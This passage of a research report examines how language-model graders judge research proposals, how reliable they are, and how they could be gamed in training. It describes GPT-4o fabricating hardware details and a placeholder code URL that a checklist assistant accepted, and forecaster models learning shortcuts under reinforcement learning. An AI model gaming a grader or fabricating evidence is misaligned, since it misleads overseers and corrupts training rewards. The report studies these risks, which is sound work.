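If models often recognise a flaw but give it too little weight, pointing them towards it should help. The team tested this on 896 pairs of plans that at least one of three strong models had judged wrongly. Accuracy rose for both Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro when the team told them that one plan contained a deliberate flaw and asked which one. It rose further when the team also named the category of flaw. Giving the models separate reviews of each plan, sorted by severity, also improved accuracy, even when they weren't told that anyone had tampered with a plan.

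Some of the improvement may be due to chance, because a model that failed a pair once could succeed on a second attempt with the same prompt. Chance wouldn't explain why naming the category of flaw helped more than saying that there was one. But a reviewer of real proposals rarely has either hint, and a model told to look for a flaw may find one in a sound plan. This test couldn't detect such false alarms because every pair contained a flaw.

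More reasoning also improved accuracy, with diminishing returns, but the choice of model mattered more. Opus 5 on its lowest reasoning setting matched or beat most other models on their highest.

### Scoring one plan at a time

During training, a grader normally scores each proposal without a matching sound version to compare it with. Ebadian and colleagues tested this kind of scoring on 1,000 of their pairs. Models rated each plan from 0 to 100 three times, and succeeded on a pair if the sound plan had the higher average. Guessing would succeed on 50% of pairs.

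Opus 5 again did best, but scored only 68.8%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.6%. Every model scored 4 to 19 points lower than in the side-by-side comparisons. Ties counted as half, so even Opus 5 rated the flawed plan at least as highly as the sound one in at least 31% of pairs. Writing a fixed rubric for each pair in advance didn't close the gap.

Ho and colleagues studied single proposals without planting flaws. They reconstructed 1,099 plans from papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR, leaving out the results. They classed plans as sound or unsound using the conference reviewers' soundness scores, and excluded papers with middling scores or too much disagreement among reviewers. On average, twelve models approved 92% of the sound plans and 74% of the unsound ones. If half of proposals were unsound, only 55% of those that passed such a review would be sound.

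Llama 3.3 approved 98% of the unsound plans, Claude Opus 4.6 approved 72% and GPT-5.4 approved 35%, though GPT-5.4 also rejected a quarter of the sound ones.

A stricter prompt, which told models to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong, cut average approval of unsound plans to 20%, but it also cut approval of sound plans to 36%. The gap between the two rates was 16 points, compared with 18 under the ordinary prompt, so the models became harsher without getting better at telling the plans apart. GPT-5.4 rejected every plan. Opus 4.6 did improve, with its gap widening from 25 points to 39.

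Models do catch gross errors. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound plans so that the experiments badly mismatched the hypotheses, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Models have more trouble with subtler flaws, which are also the kind that would remain after an agent is trained against a reviewer.

### How well do people do?

Conference reviewers had seen full papers with results, so their scores could reflect problems that aren't visible in a plan. Ho and colleagues therefore also had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the plans without the results, one researcher per plan. Models approved 65% of the plans that these researchers considered unsound, so the conference scores don't fully explain the models' leniency.

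Based on the reported rates, the researchers rejected 241 of the 327 plans, including 50 of the 119 that conference reviewers had considered sound. The researchers agreed with the conference label on 80% of plans (Cohen's κ of about 0.53). They were much stricter than the models, though they may have rejected some plans because the reconstruction left out details. People aren't always strict. The experts who rated Goel and colleagues' plans tended to accept any item that a plan addressed.

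People can also miss planted flaws. To check the quality of their pairs of sound and flawed plans, Ebadian and colleagues recruited 83 people with graduate coursework in machine learning and nine experts who had a doctorate or were close to one. One reviewer judged each of 210 pairs, seeing the two plans side by side with the differences highlighted and knowing that one contained a flaw. Even so, reviewers chose the sound plan 59% of the time, chose the flawed one 35% of the time, and were unsure about the rest.

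After choosing between the two plans in each pair, reviewers read an explanation of the flaw and decided whether it was real and serious. They accepted 166 of the flaws, but in 46 of those pairs (28%) they had first chosen the flawed plan. This suggests that a person may overlook a flaw in a plan and still recognise it when someone points it out. The 28% isn't a fair measure of human ability, because the sample favoured pairs that strong models had got wrong and the first choice was mainly meant to make people read both plans.

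Experienced researchers seem better than models at judging which proposal is better overall. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could predict which AI safety proposals such researchers prefer. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on final scores, and the test includes only 92 pairs on which they felt strongly. *TASTE* estimates human agreement at 77%, compared with 60% for Fable 5. With so few pairs, the model's result has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it may be no better than chance. The researchers' preferences also depend on more than soundness, such as whether a study is important.

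### How to read the 77.9%

The result for Opus 5 isn't an estimate of how often it would be right about ordinary proposals. Some of the labels are also doubtful. Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of pairs are valid (95% interval 81–91%), after adjusting for the difficulty of the sample. In most of the rejected pairs, the human checkers agreed that the method had changed but didn't think the change clearly made it worse.

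Doubtful pairs were more common among the ones models got wrong. The checkers accepted 66% of the flaws that all three strong models had missed, compared with 93% of those that at least two had caught. Removing the estimated share of invalid pairs would raise the three models' average score from 69% to about 74%, so bad labels explain only a small part of their errors.

The team also removed pairs that a group of models had found easy, so Opus 5's score could depend heavily on this filter. As a hypothetical example, if the team had removed as many pairs as it kept, and Opus 5 would have solved every removed pair, its score on the full set would have been 89%.

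Other features make the test easier than real reviewing. A real proposal can have several interacting weaknesses, and reviewers have no sound copy to help locate them. Ebadian and colleagues therefore regard their accuracy figures as optimistic. Language models also invented the flaws and checked that they were detectable, so the test probably contains few flaws that such models can't recognise.

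Most importantly, nobody optimised the flawed plans against a reviewer. The filter did favour flaws that some models had missed, but an agent in training can try thousands of variations against the same grader. The average model with the strict prompt missed 20% of unsound plans. A reviewer with that miss rate would pass at least one of ten flawed drafts 89% of the time if its mistakes were independent. Drafts from one agent will often share a fault, which lowers that figure. But an agent that learns from each score can move towards the faults that pass, so optimised proposals may well be harder to judge than plans with planted flaws. Pairs like these could help monitor a grader during training, but a good score on them wouldn't guarantee that the grader would catch the flaws in proposals from an agent trained against it.

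### Polishing a paper without changing the research

Research on whole papers gives some idea of how far presentation alone can move a score. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) used 984 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for language technology conferences. One copy of a language model reviewed each paper and another edited it in response, for ten rounds. In the main experiment, the editor could make only superficial changes.

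| Treatment | Score rose | Score stayed the same | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits, only repeated reviews | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Superficial edits | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Edits with permission to fabricate evidence | 36% | 36% | 28% |

The 36% is less striking when compared with the first row, where more than a quarter of papers scored higher with no edits at all. Without edits, slightly more scores fell than rose, but after superficial editing, rises exceeded falls by 14 percentage points. The average effect was small, at 0.2 standard deviations, but it was larger for papers that human reviewers had rejected, where 42% of scores rose and 19% fell. Allowing the model to fabricate didn't help overall. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the model rarely invented evidence, or that its additions made the papers inconsistent.

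Clearer writing may deserve a somewhat higher score, and no human reviewers read the edited papers. The same model edited and reviewed the papers, so the effect might be weaker with a different reviewer.

The study also shows that reviews are noisy. Two people's overall scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.26. The best model's correlation with human scores averaged 0.28 across prompts, but this figure is inflated because the calculation compared each of the model's scores with the closest human one. When four models each reviewed the same papers three times with the same prompt, at least one score differed for 41% of papers.

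Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, controlled the wording more closely. They had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a hedged version of each of 504 ICLR papers, with instructions to preserve the scientific content, and gave both to six model reviewers. Each reviewer scored the confident version higher more often than the hedged one, by a factor of 1.3 to 7.0. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer, 21% of papers passed the acceptance threshold only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the hedged one. Versions with features of native and non-native English received similar scores, with no statistically significant differences.

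The reviewers seem to penalize caution more than they reward confidence. All six scored the hedged versions below the original papers, while only two scored the confident versions above the originals. However, the hedged versions also differed more from the originals than the confident versions did, with about 14 hedging expressions per thousand words compared with 1.5 in the originals. That much hedging may weaken a paper's claims, in which case lower scores could be partly fair. But when Macharla Vasu and colleagues added hedges to the confident versions and left the surrounding text alone, all three models tested still gave lower scores.

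If graders treat proposals the same way, an agent that admits what its design may fail to show would score lower than one that presents the same design more confidently. Selection would then favour the more confident text, even though the experiment is the same.

Style can influence human reviewers too. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment that found preliminary evidence that people rate the same abstract lower when its English seems less native. They also cite a 2026 study in which, in many fields, length and linguistic complexity were more strongly associated with ChatGPT's ratings of research than with experts' ratings.

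A model reviewer can agree closely with human scores and still favor confident wording. Of the six model reviewers, Sonnet 4.6 agreed most with human reviewers on the original papers, and by the team's measure it agreed with them more than they agreed with each other. It also had the strongest preference for confident wording, so a developer who chose a grader by its agreement with people would have picked the one most influenced by tone.

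## What happened when human scientists had to satisfy design checks?

Journals and research funders checked study designs long before anyone trained a model on review scores, and scientists had much the same incentive as such a model to satisfy the checks. Some of these checks mostly changed what researchers wrote, but Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews a design and commits to publishing the study whatever the result, seem to have changed more than that.

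### Working backwards from an affordable sample

In a sample-size calculation, researchers are supposed to start with the effect they want to detect and work out how many participants they need. They can also run the calculation backwards. For 80% power and a two-sided 5% test, the formula given earlier rearranges to

d = 2.8 × √(2/n)

where n is the number of participants per arm and d is the effect in standard deviations. A team that can afford 25 per arm gets 2.8 × 0.283 = 0.79. It can then write that it expects an effect of 0.8 standard deviations and that 25 per arm gives about 80% power to detect it. The arithmetic is correct, and a reader can't tell from the sentence that the team chose the effect to fit its budget. Schulz and Grimes, writing in *The Lancet* in 2005, called this the "sample size samba".

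| Participants per arm that the team can afford | Effect it must assume for 80% power | Actual power if the true effect is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.79 | 29% |
| 50 | 0.56 | 52% |
| 100 | 0.40 | 81% |
| 200 | 0.28 | 98% |

If the true effect is 0.4 standard deviations, the researchers can't learn much from the smallest of these studies. A non-significant result is 71% likely if the treatment works and 95% likely if it does nothing, so it is only weak evidence against the treatment. With 25 per arm, a difference has to reach 0.55 standard deviations to be significant, so any significant estimate in the treatment's favour overestimates the effect by more than a third.

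More participants would fix this design, though they would not fix a confounded one. The team has no money to recruit more. It could admit that the study can detect only very large effects, but a reviewer might then reject it.

### How good were the calculations?

The demand for sample-size calculations got researchers to include them. *Reporting of sample size calculation in randomised controlled trials* (Charles, Giraudeau and colleagues, 2009) cited earlier reviews in which the share of trial reports describing a calculation rose from 4% in 1980 to 83% in 2002. The team also examined 215 trials that six leading medical journals had published in 2005 and 2006. All but ten reported a calculation, though only 113 (53%) gave every figure needed to repeat it.

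The team repeated the calculation for 157 trials, sometimes assuming a standard 5% two-sided test where the report didn't specify one. Their answer differed from the published target by more than 10% in 47 trials (30%) and by more than half in ten. They also compared the assumptions about the control group, such as how many untreated patients would have a heart attack, with what happened in the trial. The assumption was off by more than 30% in nearly a third of the trials they could check. Only 73 of the 215 trials (34%) had a calculation that was reproducible, accurate and based on roughly correct assumptions about the control group.

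These figures show that many calculations were poor, but they don't show that researchers were working backwards. Charles and colleagues point out that nobody could establish this from published reports, because the adjustment happens in conversations between investigators and statisticians. If the errors came from a wish for smaller samples, most of them should have made the samples too small. But of the 47 inaccurate calculations, 28 gave a larger sample than necessary and 19 a smaller one. The assumptions about control groups were too high and too low about equally often. However, an earlier study by Vickers, which Charles and colleagues cite, found that in 80% of comparisons the outcomes varied more than the researchers had assumed, which would have left their trials with less power than planned.

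The assumed treatment effect is the easiest figure to adjust, since nobody knows the true effect before the trial. Of the 186 reports that stated this assumption, only 50 gave a reason for it. Most of those cited another trial or treatment, and just seven argued that an effect of that size would matter to patients. Some assumptions, or at least the accounts of them, also seem to have changed by the final report. For 31 trials, a separate article on the design gave the figures behind the calculation, and for 16 of these the final report gave different assumptions.

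Trial protocols resemble research agents' proposals more closely than published papers do. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing protocols, cites reviews of two samples of protocols from 2016. In both samples, 99% of protocols stated a sample size, but only 57% in one and 78% in the other stated the outcome values the researchers had assumed in calculating it. A reviewer with a checklist item for "sample size" would pass nearly all of these protocols, including many that omit the assumed values.

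Asking for a power analysis may not lead to larger studies either. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020) cites another study, by much the same team, of preregistrations and proposals to review boards. In that study, recommending a power analysis made researchers more likely to include a formal one but didn't increase their sample sizes. Researchers may have fitted the analysis to a sample size they had already chosen, or their planned samples may already have been large enough.

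Several statisticians have objected to the requirement itself. The James Lind Library's *Recognition of the need for adequate numbers of observations in clinical trials*, a history of the subject, lists warnings going back to 1985 about the "ritual" of power calculations based on uncertain guesses. Charles and colleagues suggested that journals either make the calculations more transparent or, if they matter so little, consider dropping them.

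### A mandatory checklist for animal studies

The ARRIVE guidelines, published in 2010, list what a paper on animal research should report, such as how the researchers assigned animals to groups and whether the people measuring outcomes knew each animal's group. Many journals endorsed the guidelines, but the papers improved little. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested whether requiring a completed checklist would help.

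Researchers randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* in 2015 into two groups. Authors in one group had to complete an ARRIVE checklist and give the page on which they addressed each item. Manuscripts in the other group went through the normal process. Neither authors nor peer reviewers knew about the experiment. The journal accepted 672 of the papers, and trained assessors, who didn't know which group a paper belonged to, scored each one on the 38 subitems of the ARRIVE guidelines.

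No paper in either group complied fully. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant subitems without the checklist and 39.5% with it. The share of papers that described how the animals were kept (food, light cycle, water and so on) rose from 52% to 74%. No other subitem improved significantly.

The checklist probably helped a little elsewhere. Compliance was higher in the checklist group on 29 of the 38 subitems and lower on six. The trial was too small to detect modest changes in individual items. In an exploratory analysis, the share of papers that stated whether the researchers had assigned animals at random rose from 29% to 42%, but an author could meet that item by writing that the assignment wasn't random. The share of papers reporting that outcome assessors didn't know which group each animal was in stayed at 19%.

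The authors had finished their experiments before they saw the checklist, so it could only improve how they described the work. The detail that improved most is one that any laboratory can supply afterwards, but a team that never randomised its animals can't do so while revising the manuscript. An agent's proposal is reviewed before the study begins, when randomisation can still be added, so this trial may understate how much a checklist could improve a proposal.

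Nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, and Hair and colleagues think this is one reason for the weak effect. They cite evidence that reporting improved at ten *Nature* journals that introduced a mandatory checklist at the first revision, though this came from a non-randomised comparison between journals. Without a check, authors can also claim more than they did. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* (2023) looked at 250 animal studies from 2018. Eighteen claimed to follow ARRIVE, but none came close to full compliance. Three papers included a completed checklist, and these checklists contained claims that didn't match the papers.

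Checking a paper properly is hard even for trained people. When two of Hair and colleagues' assessors read the same paper, they agreed almost perfectly on whether the title named the species (κ = 0.90), but they agreed no more often than chance would predict on whether the authors had specified the unit of analysis for at least one test (κ = −0.03). The unit of analysis matters a great deal to the conclusion. If researchers give a drug to all ten mice in one cage and nothing to the ten in another, they have twenty mice but only one cage per treatment, so any other difference between the cages could explain the result. A reward based on such a checklist would be close to random for the unit of analysis, even though it would be dependable for the title.

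### The NeurIPS checklist assistant

Authors who submit papers to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, have to answer 15 questions on topics such as limitations, error bars and computing resources. They answer yes, no or not applicable, and add a short justification. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports what happened when the conference offered authors an assistant based on GPT-4 in 2024. The assistant read the paper along with each answer and either raised no concerns or asked for improvements. Participation was voluntary, and only the authors saw the feedback.

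About 70% of the 63 authors who answered the follow-up survey found the assistant useful, and a similar share planned changes. These changes concerned the checklist at least as much as the paper. Of the 35 responses that described specific changes, 14 mentioned better justifications for the checklist answers, six mentioned adding details about experiments, data or computing, and no more than two mentioned limitations or standard errors.

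The resubmissions followed the same pattern. In 39 of the 40 cases where authors submitted a paper twice, they rewrote at least one justification. More than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. When authors changed a justification, the assistant's verdict improved 13% of the time and worsened 5% of the time. When they changed neither the answer nor the justification, it improved 7% of the time and worsened 12% of the time. The numbers are small, and the authors may also have improved the papers themselves. A longer justification can also be useful if it points readers to something they would otherwise miss.

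Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether authors could get better marks without improving their papers. They had GPT-4o rewrite the original justifications in response to the assistant's feedback, leaving the papers unchanged. It had three attempts and kept its highest-scoring version for each question. Because a high score could be luck, the team had the assistant score the chosen versions three more times for each of the 234 submissions. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions.

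Some of the new justifications were false. GPT-4o described hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper and gave a placeholder web address as the location of the code, and the assistant accepted both. The study doesn't report how much of the overall gain depended on such fabrication. The assistant had the paper's text and could have noticed that the hardware wasn't there, but it was instructed to help honest authors and wasn't designed to catch cheating.

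This early result came from models now several generations old. In the 2026 experiment by Hatzel and colleagues described earlier, permission to fabricate evidence gave no overall advantage, which may mean that newer reviewers are harder to fool this way. But the reviewers in that experiment assessed whole papers, where an invented detail can clash with the rest of the text. The NeurIPS assistant handled each question separately, as many rubric graders do.

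### Preregistration and the specificity of plans

Preregistration is meant to stop researchers from choosing their analysis after seeing which one gives the result they want, but it can only work if the plan is specific. Bakker and colleagues compared two preregistration forms on the OSF, an online platform for research plans. One form gave almost no guidance, while the other had 26 questions with detailed instructions. The more detailed form came from a competition that offered 1,000 prizes of $1,000 to researchers who completed it and later published the study. Staff checked the competition plans for completeness but didn't judge the quality of the research.

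The team scored 53 plans on the open form and 52 on the structured one. For each of 29 choices that researchers could exploit, a plan scored 0 if it left the choice open, 1 if it partly restricted the choice and 2 if it settled the choice. A score of 3 also required an explicit promise not to do anything else. The median plan averaged 0.57 on the open form and 0.81 on the structured one. The table gives the results for five of these choices, with scores of 2 and 3 combined.

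| What the plan should specify | Open form: not at all / partly / fully | Structured form: not at all / partly / fully |
|---|---|---|
| What will count as evidence for the hypothesis | 85% / 13% / 2% | 2% / 88% / 10% |
| The statistical model | 38% / 40% / 23% | 2% / 65% / 33% |
| What to do about missing data | 81% / 19% / 0% | 29% / 63% / 6% |
| What to do about outliers | 85% / 6% / 9% | 58% / 19% / 23% |
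| A well-founded power analysis | 58% / 11% / 30% | 50% / 4% / 46% |

When the form asked directly about the evidence and the model, almost every plan said something about them, but the answers were usually partial. Some plans did become fully specific, so the questions improved more than how the plans looked. However, researchers chose their own form, and those who wanted to plan carefully may have preferred the structured one. Bakker and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the difference, because researchers who didn't care about preregistration could have skipped it.

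On one item, a plan could score worse for an honest answer than for saying nothing. Plans on the open form hardly ever mentioned blinding (keeping participants or experimenters unaware of who gets which treatment), and the coders marked the item as not applicable. The structured form asked about blinding, and many researchers replied that they wouldn't use it or that it didn't apply. Their plans got zero. Bakker and colleagues noticed that these scores were misleading but kept them because they had preregistered their scoring rules. A model trained on such a rule could learn to avoid mentioning blinding.

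A fully specific plan can still be unsound, because fixing the analysis in advance doesn't remove a confound. It also isn't always clear what a plan is testing. Two coders reading the same preregistration agreed on the number of hypotheses only 14% of the time.

### Registered Reports

In a Registered Report, reviewers judge the question and the method before the researchers collect the data, so the researchers can still change the design. If the plan passes, the journal agrees in principle to publish the study whatever the results. This is the closest human equivalent to scoring an agent's proposals, and the best evidence for design review.

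Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) had 353 researchers review published papers in psychology and neuroscience. Each reviewed one of 29 Registered Reports and a comparable paper published in the ordinary way. According to The Publication Plan's *Are Registered Reports living up to expectations* (2021), the Registered Reports scored higher on average on all 19 criteria, and the difference was largest for the rigour of the methods and analysis. They also didn't score lower on novelty or creativity, which critics might have expected advance review to reduce.

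The researchers who wrote the Registered Reports had chosen the format, and they may already have been more careful than other researchers. Matching the papers by subject can't remove that difference. Several members of the team also work at the Center for Open Science, which promotes the format. The study again measured quality by reviewers' opinions, so it can't reveal faults that reviewers tend to miss. A randomised trial would deal with the self-selection, and *NSF Science of Science Proposal* (Nosek, 2022) sets out a plan for one.

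Registered Reports also report positive results much less often than other papers. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that the first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers but in only 44% of 71 Registered Reports.

A short calculation shows why 96% is hard to believe. If a share p of the tested hypotheses is true and researchers report every test honestly, the share of positive results is

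p × power + (1 − p) × 0.05

Even if every hypothesis were true, studies would need 96% power to produce 96% positive results. If half of the hypotheses were true and studies had the conventional 80% power, 42.5% of results would be positive, which is close to the share in the Registered Reports. Unless ordinary studies have far more power than is conventional and test hypotheses that are nearly always right, the ordinary literature must leave out many negative results or contain many false positives. Scheel and colleagues think it plausible that Registered Reports have a lower share of positive results because they reduce these two biases. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they doubt.

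The drop to 44% is weaker evidence that the designs got better. A promise to publish every result would lower the share of positive findings even if the reviewers improved none of the plans. The share would again be 44% under quite different assumptions, such as 80% of the hypotheses being true and the studies having only 54% power. So the results support the commitment to publish, but the evidence for the design review comes mainly from the reviewers' ratings.

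A Registered Report also gives researchers more reason to please the design reviewer than an ordinary paper does, because acceptance depends largely on the plan. But nothing in the ratings suggests that this made the methods worse. Detailed review by people who can ask for changes seems to work better than a form that only requires an answer, though no study has compared the two with the same researchers.

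### How far does the comparison with agents go?

Scientists get much less practice with their reviewers than agents do. The typical paper accepted in the *PLOS ONE* trial went through one round of resubmission, whereas a policy in training may submit many thousands of drafts to the same grader. Human reviewers also disagree a good deal, so learning one reviewer's preferences may not help an author with the next. The closest parallel in human science is the NeurIPS test, in which a model had only three attempts to rewrite text against a fixed checker.

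Scientists also face consequences after the review. They usually have to run the study they proposed, so a hopeless design may waste years of their time. Colleagues read the result, sometimes try to repeat it, and remember who did the work. Even with these pressures, many of the plans and reports that went through human design checks were incomplete. An agent that only writes proposals is rewarded before anyone runs the study, so it may face no pressure beyond the grader's score unless its developers add some.

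Unlike a human scientist, an agent has no salary or laboratory to protect, and so no reason to prefer a sample of 25. It would have a reason if it were rewarded for both low cost and adequate power. The guidelines that Goel and colleagues gave their grader, for example, penalised unnecessary cost as well as poor justification. An agent could satisfy both criteria by assuming a large effect, as an underfunded team might. Nobody has tested whether trained agents do this, but a simple test would be to give an agent the same question with different budgets and see whether the effect it claims to expect shrinks as the budget grows.

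## Do highly rated proposals hold up when the experiments are run?

A reviewer's score for a proposal is partly a prediction, and the only way to check it is to run the study. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, did this for 43 research ideas, some from people and some from a language model. Reviewers gave the AI ideas significantly higher scores before execution, but that advantage had disappeared afterwards.

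The ideas came from an earlier study in which experts and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed new ways of prompting language models. The agent drafted seed ideas from retrieved papers, expanded them into proposals and had a language model rank them. For the new study, 43 researchers each chose their preferred topics and received a random idea from those topics, without knowing its source. The agent had written 24 of the ideas and people had written 19. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper.

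Another 58 researchers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. They came from much the same population as the people who had scored the written ideas, and used a similar form with a ten-point scale.

| Measure | AI ideas: before → after | Change | Human ideas: before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 |
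| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas fell significantly further than the human ideas on all four measures.

### Did the human ideas turn out better?

After execution, the human ideas scored 0.66 points higher for effectiveness, reversing the earlier order. The difference was significant when Si and colleagues treated each of the 181 reviews as an independent data point (p = 0.01), but not when they used each idea's average score as one data point (p = 0.27).

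The second test is the right one for a claim about AI ideas in general. Four or five people reviewed each project, and if the method had failed, they all saw the same results. If two reviews of the same project have a correlation of 0.5, the 181 reviews carry about as much information as 70 independent ones, and the standard error of the difference rises from 0.30 to 0.49. The gap of 0.66 is then only 1.3 standard errors, so the true difference could lie between about 0.3 points in favour of the AI ideas and 1.6 points in favour of the human ones.

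The AI ideas started 1.17 points ahead of the human ideas on effectiveness and finished 0.66 behind, so their scores fell 1.83 points further. This difference is easier to detect than the final gap because it also includes the lead the AI ideas had before anyone ran an experiment, which makes up nearly two thirds of it. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

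Scores given before execution were also of little use for choosing among the AI ideas. The correlation between scores before and after execution was 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.32 for excitement. These estimates are rough, since with 24 ideas a correlation of 0.17 is compatible with anything from about −0.25 to 0.54. Disagreement among reviewers also pulls such correlations towards zero. The correlations for the human ideas were no stronger.

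### What the reviewers missed

Reviewers of the written ideas often assumed that the method would work. One found an idea exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. After the experiments were run, reviewers could see whether the method had produced those improvements.

They also noticed faults in the experiments that reviewers of the written ideas had rarely discussed. One project compared its method only with the simplest baselines, and another didn't use the same metrics as earlier work. A careful reader could have found some of these faults in the plan, but they seem to have been easier to spot once the experiments had been run.

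Some plans would not have worked as written. One AI idea called for data from a dataset that doesn't exist, and another needed information about speakers' backgrounds that its two datasets lacked. The researchers replaced or removed these datasets, and in other projects they added stronger baselines. Later reviewers therefore judged partly repaired designs, so the study may understate the faults in the original proposals.

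Some designs also became weaker when the experiments were run. Six AI ideas included an evaluation by human judges, such as native speakers or cultural experts, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. In one case, the promised native speakers had been a major reason for a high excitement score, and a later reviewer complained that there was no human evaluation. Leaving out these six ideas doesn't change the main result, but this case shows how a proposal can score higher by promising an expensive evaluation that isn't carried out.

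Nobody had trained the agent on these reviewers' scores, so the gap is not evidence of over-optimisation. A trained agent might show a larger gap, or a smaller one if training also improved its designs. The ideas also covered only prompting methods, and the model that generated them is now more than two years old.

A disappointing result also doesn't mean the design was invalid. Reviewers scoring effectiveness considered whether the method beat established baselines, so a perfect test of a useless method would score low on effectiveness. Soundness, which covers the quality of the experiments, was scored separately but only after execution, so nobody knows whether it fell. The two scores had a correlation of 0.44 across reviews, so one explains only about a fifth of the variance in the other.

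A smaller study also casts doubt on judging ideas from text alone. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, gave a judge 26 pairs of ideas, each pairing the version researchers had carried out with an untested rewrite. The judge preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and letting it search the literature didn't prevent this. Some of those rewrites may have been better ideas, but the judge had no results showing that they were.

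### Forecasting which idea will win

Si and colleagues suggest training models to predict how well an idea will work and then using the predictions as a reward. This would replace a reviewer's opinion with a forecast that developers can check against real outcomes.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) describes such a forecaster, built from public leaderboards for language tasks. The model reads a research goal and descriptions of two published methods, with the results removed, and predicts which scored higher on the benchmark. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 10,600 pairs was right on 77.1% of test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Guessing would score 25%, because the model again had to choose correctly with the two methods presented in either order.

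The test used new ideas but many of the same benchmarks as the training data. On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, the trained model's accuracy fell to 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5's. This set also included pairs with close results, which the main test had filtered out, so the change of field may not explain the whole drop.

The forecaster learned shortcuts during training. One version, trained with reinforcement learning, stopped writing reasoning before its answer. When the team penalised short responses, the model repeated three or four sentences instead. Another version justified its choices by calling one idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

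An agent trained against this forecaster could exploit a similar weakness. Newer methods tend to win on leaderboards, and most of the trained models favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs. An agent might therefore raise its predicted score by describing an ordinary method in the vocabulary of recent work. Accuracy hardly changed when another model paraphrased the winning ideas, which is reassuring, but those paraphrases weren't meant to fool the forecaster. Mule and colleagues propose using their model as a reward but haven't tested it in a system that generates ideas.

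Empty promises are less likely to mislead a forecast based on code, because a program contains the procedure that will run, whereas a proposal may only describe it. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 5,000 pairs of machine-learning programs that had already run. The model picked the better program in 79.4% of new pairs, compared with 53% to 62% for general-purpose language models. But neither forecaster judges whether an experiment can answer its question. A forecaster can correctly predict that a method will win on a benchmark even when the win comes from a larger model or from test data that leaked into the method's training.

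### Matching papers that don't exist yet

Another approach is to compare a proposal with later research. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a research question and up to five earlier papers, and had it write a hypothesis, a method, claims of novelty and an experimental plan. To score the proposal, they retrieved the ten most similar papers from the following year, had a language model rate how well the proposal matched each one, and used the highest rating.

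The team trained models to imitate proposals reconstructed from papers published in 2024, then tested the models against papers from 2025. The largest model's overall score rose 10.6%, from 63.0 to 69.7. Graduate students also preferred its proposals to the untrained model's, including on soundness.

However, the score for experimental details did not improve significantly in two of the three models and fell significantly in the third. The training mostly helped the models anticipate what researchers would study and which methods they would try. It helped much less with the experimental details, which determine whether the study can answer its question.

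The team also had a coding agent carry out two of the proposals. They report that one, a new prompting method, improved accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 4.17%, from 48 correct answers out of 100 to 50, which could easily be chance. The comparison was also unfair, a flaw that Ebadian and colleagues planted in some of their test proposals, because the new method made about 14 model calls per problem and the best baseline made five. On a logical reasoning benchmark, the new method did worse than the baseline (88% against 92%).

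The easiest way to game this score is to propose whatever is popular. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model optimised purely for it would drift towards mainstream topics, and that an original proposal could score badly because nobody pursued it. Conventional experiments also score well, whether or not they suit the question. Developers who trained directly on the score would have to watch for proposals that exploit how the judge decides what counts as a match. The results so far don't test the effects of such training, because the models learned from examples and never received the score as a reward.

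### Predicted results as the reward

Predicting an experiment's result is the most direct substitute for running it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested this with more than 2,600 real experiments on language models, which had used about 172,000 hours on H100 chips. A language model read a proposed change, such as a new optimiser, and estimated how much it would improve performance. The average correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.51 without past results and 0.77 with records of earlier experiments in the same setting.

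*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (August 2026) had already used predicted outcomes in place of real ones as a reward, and it warns that the predictions can be wrong. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how wrong such predictions become as training goes on.

The team trained a 27-billion-parameter model to propose changes to how another language model learns. GPT-6 Sol predicted the improvement from each proposal using 100 records of real experiments, and this prediction was the main part of the reward. Training used an algorithm related to GRPO, with proposals in groups of eight. The team estimated that running every proposal in a training set-up of this kind could cost over $16 million.

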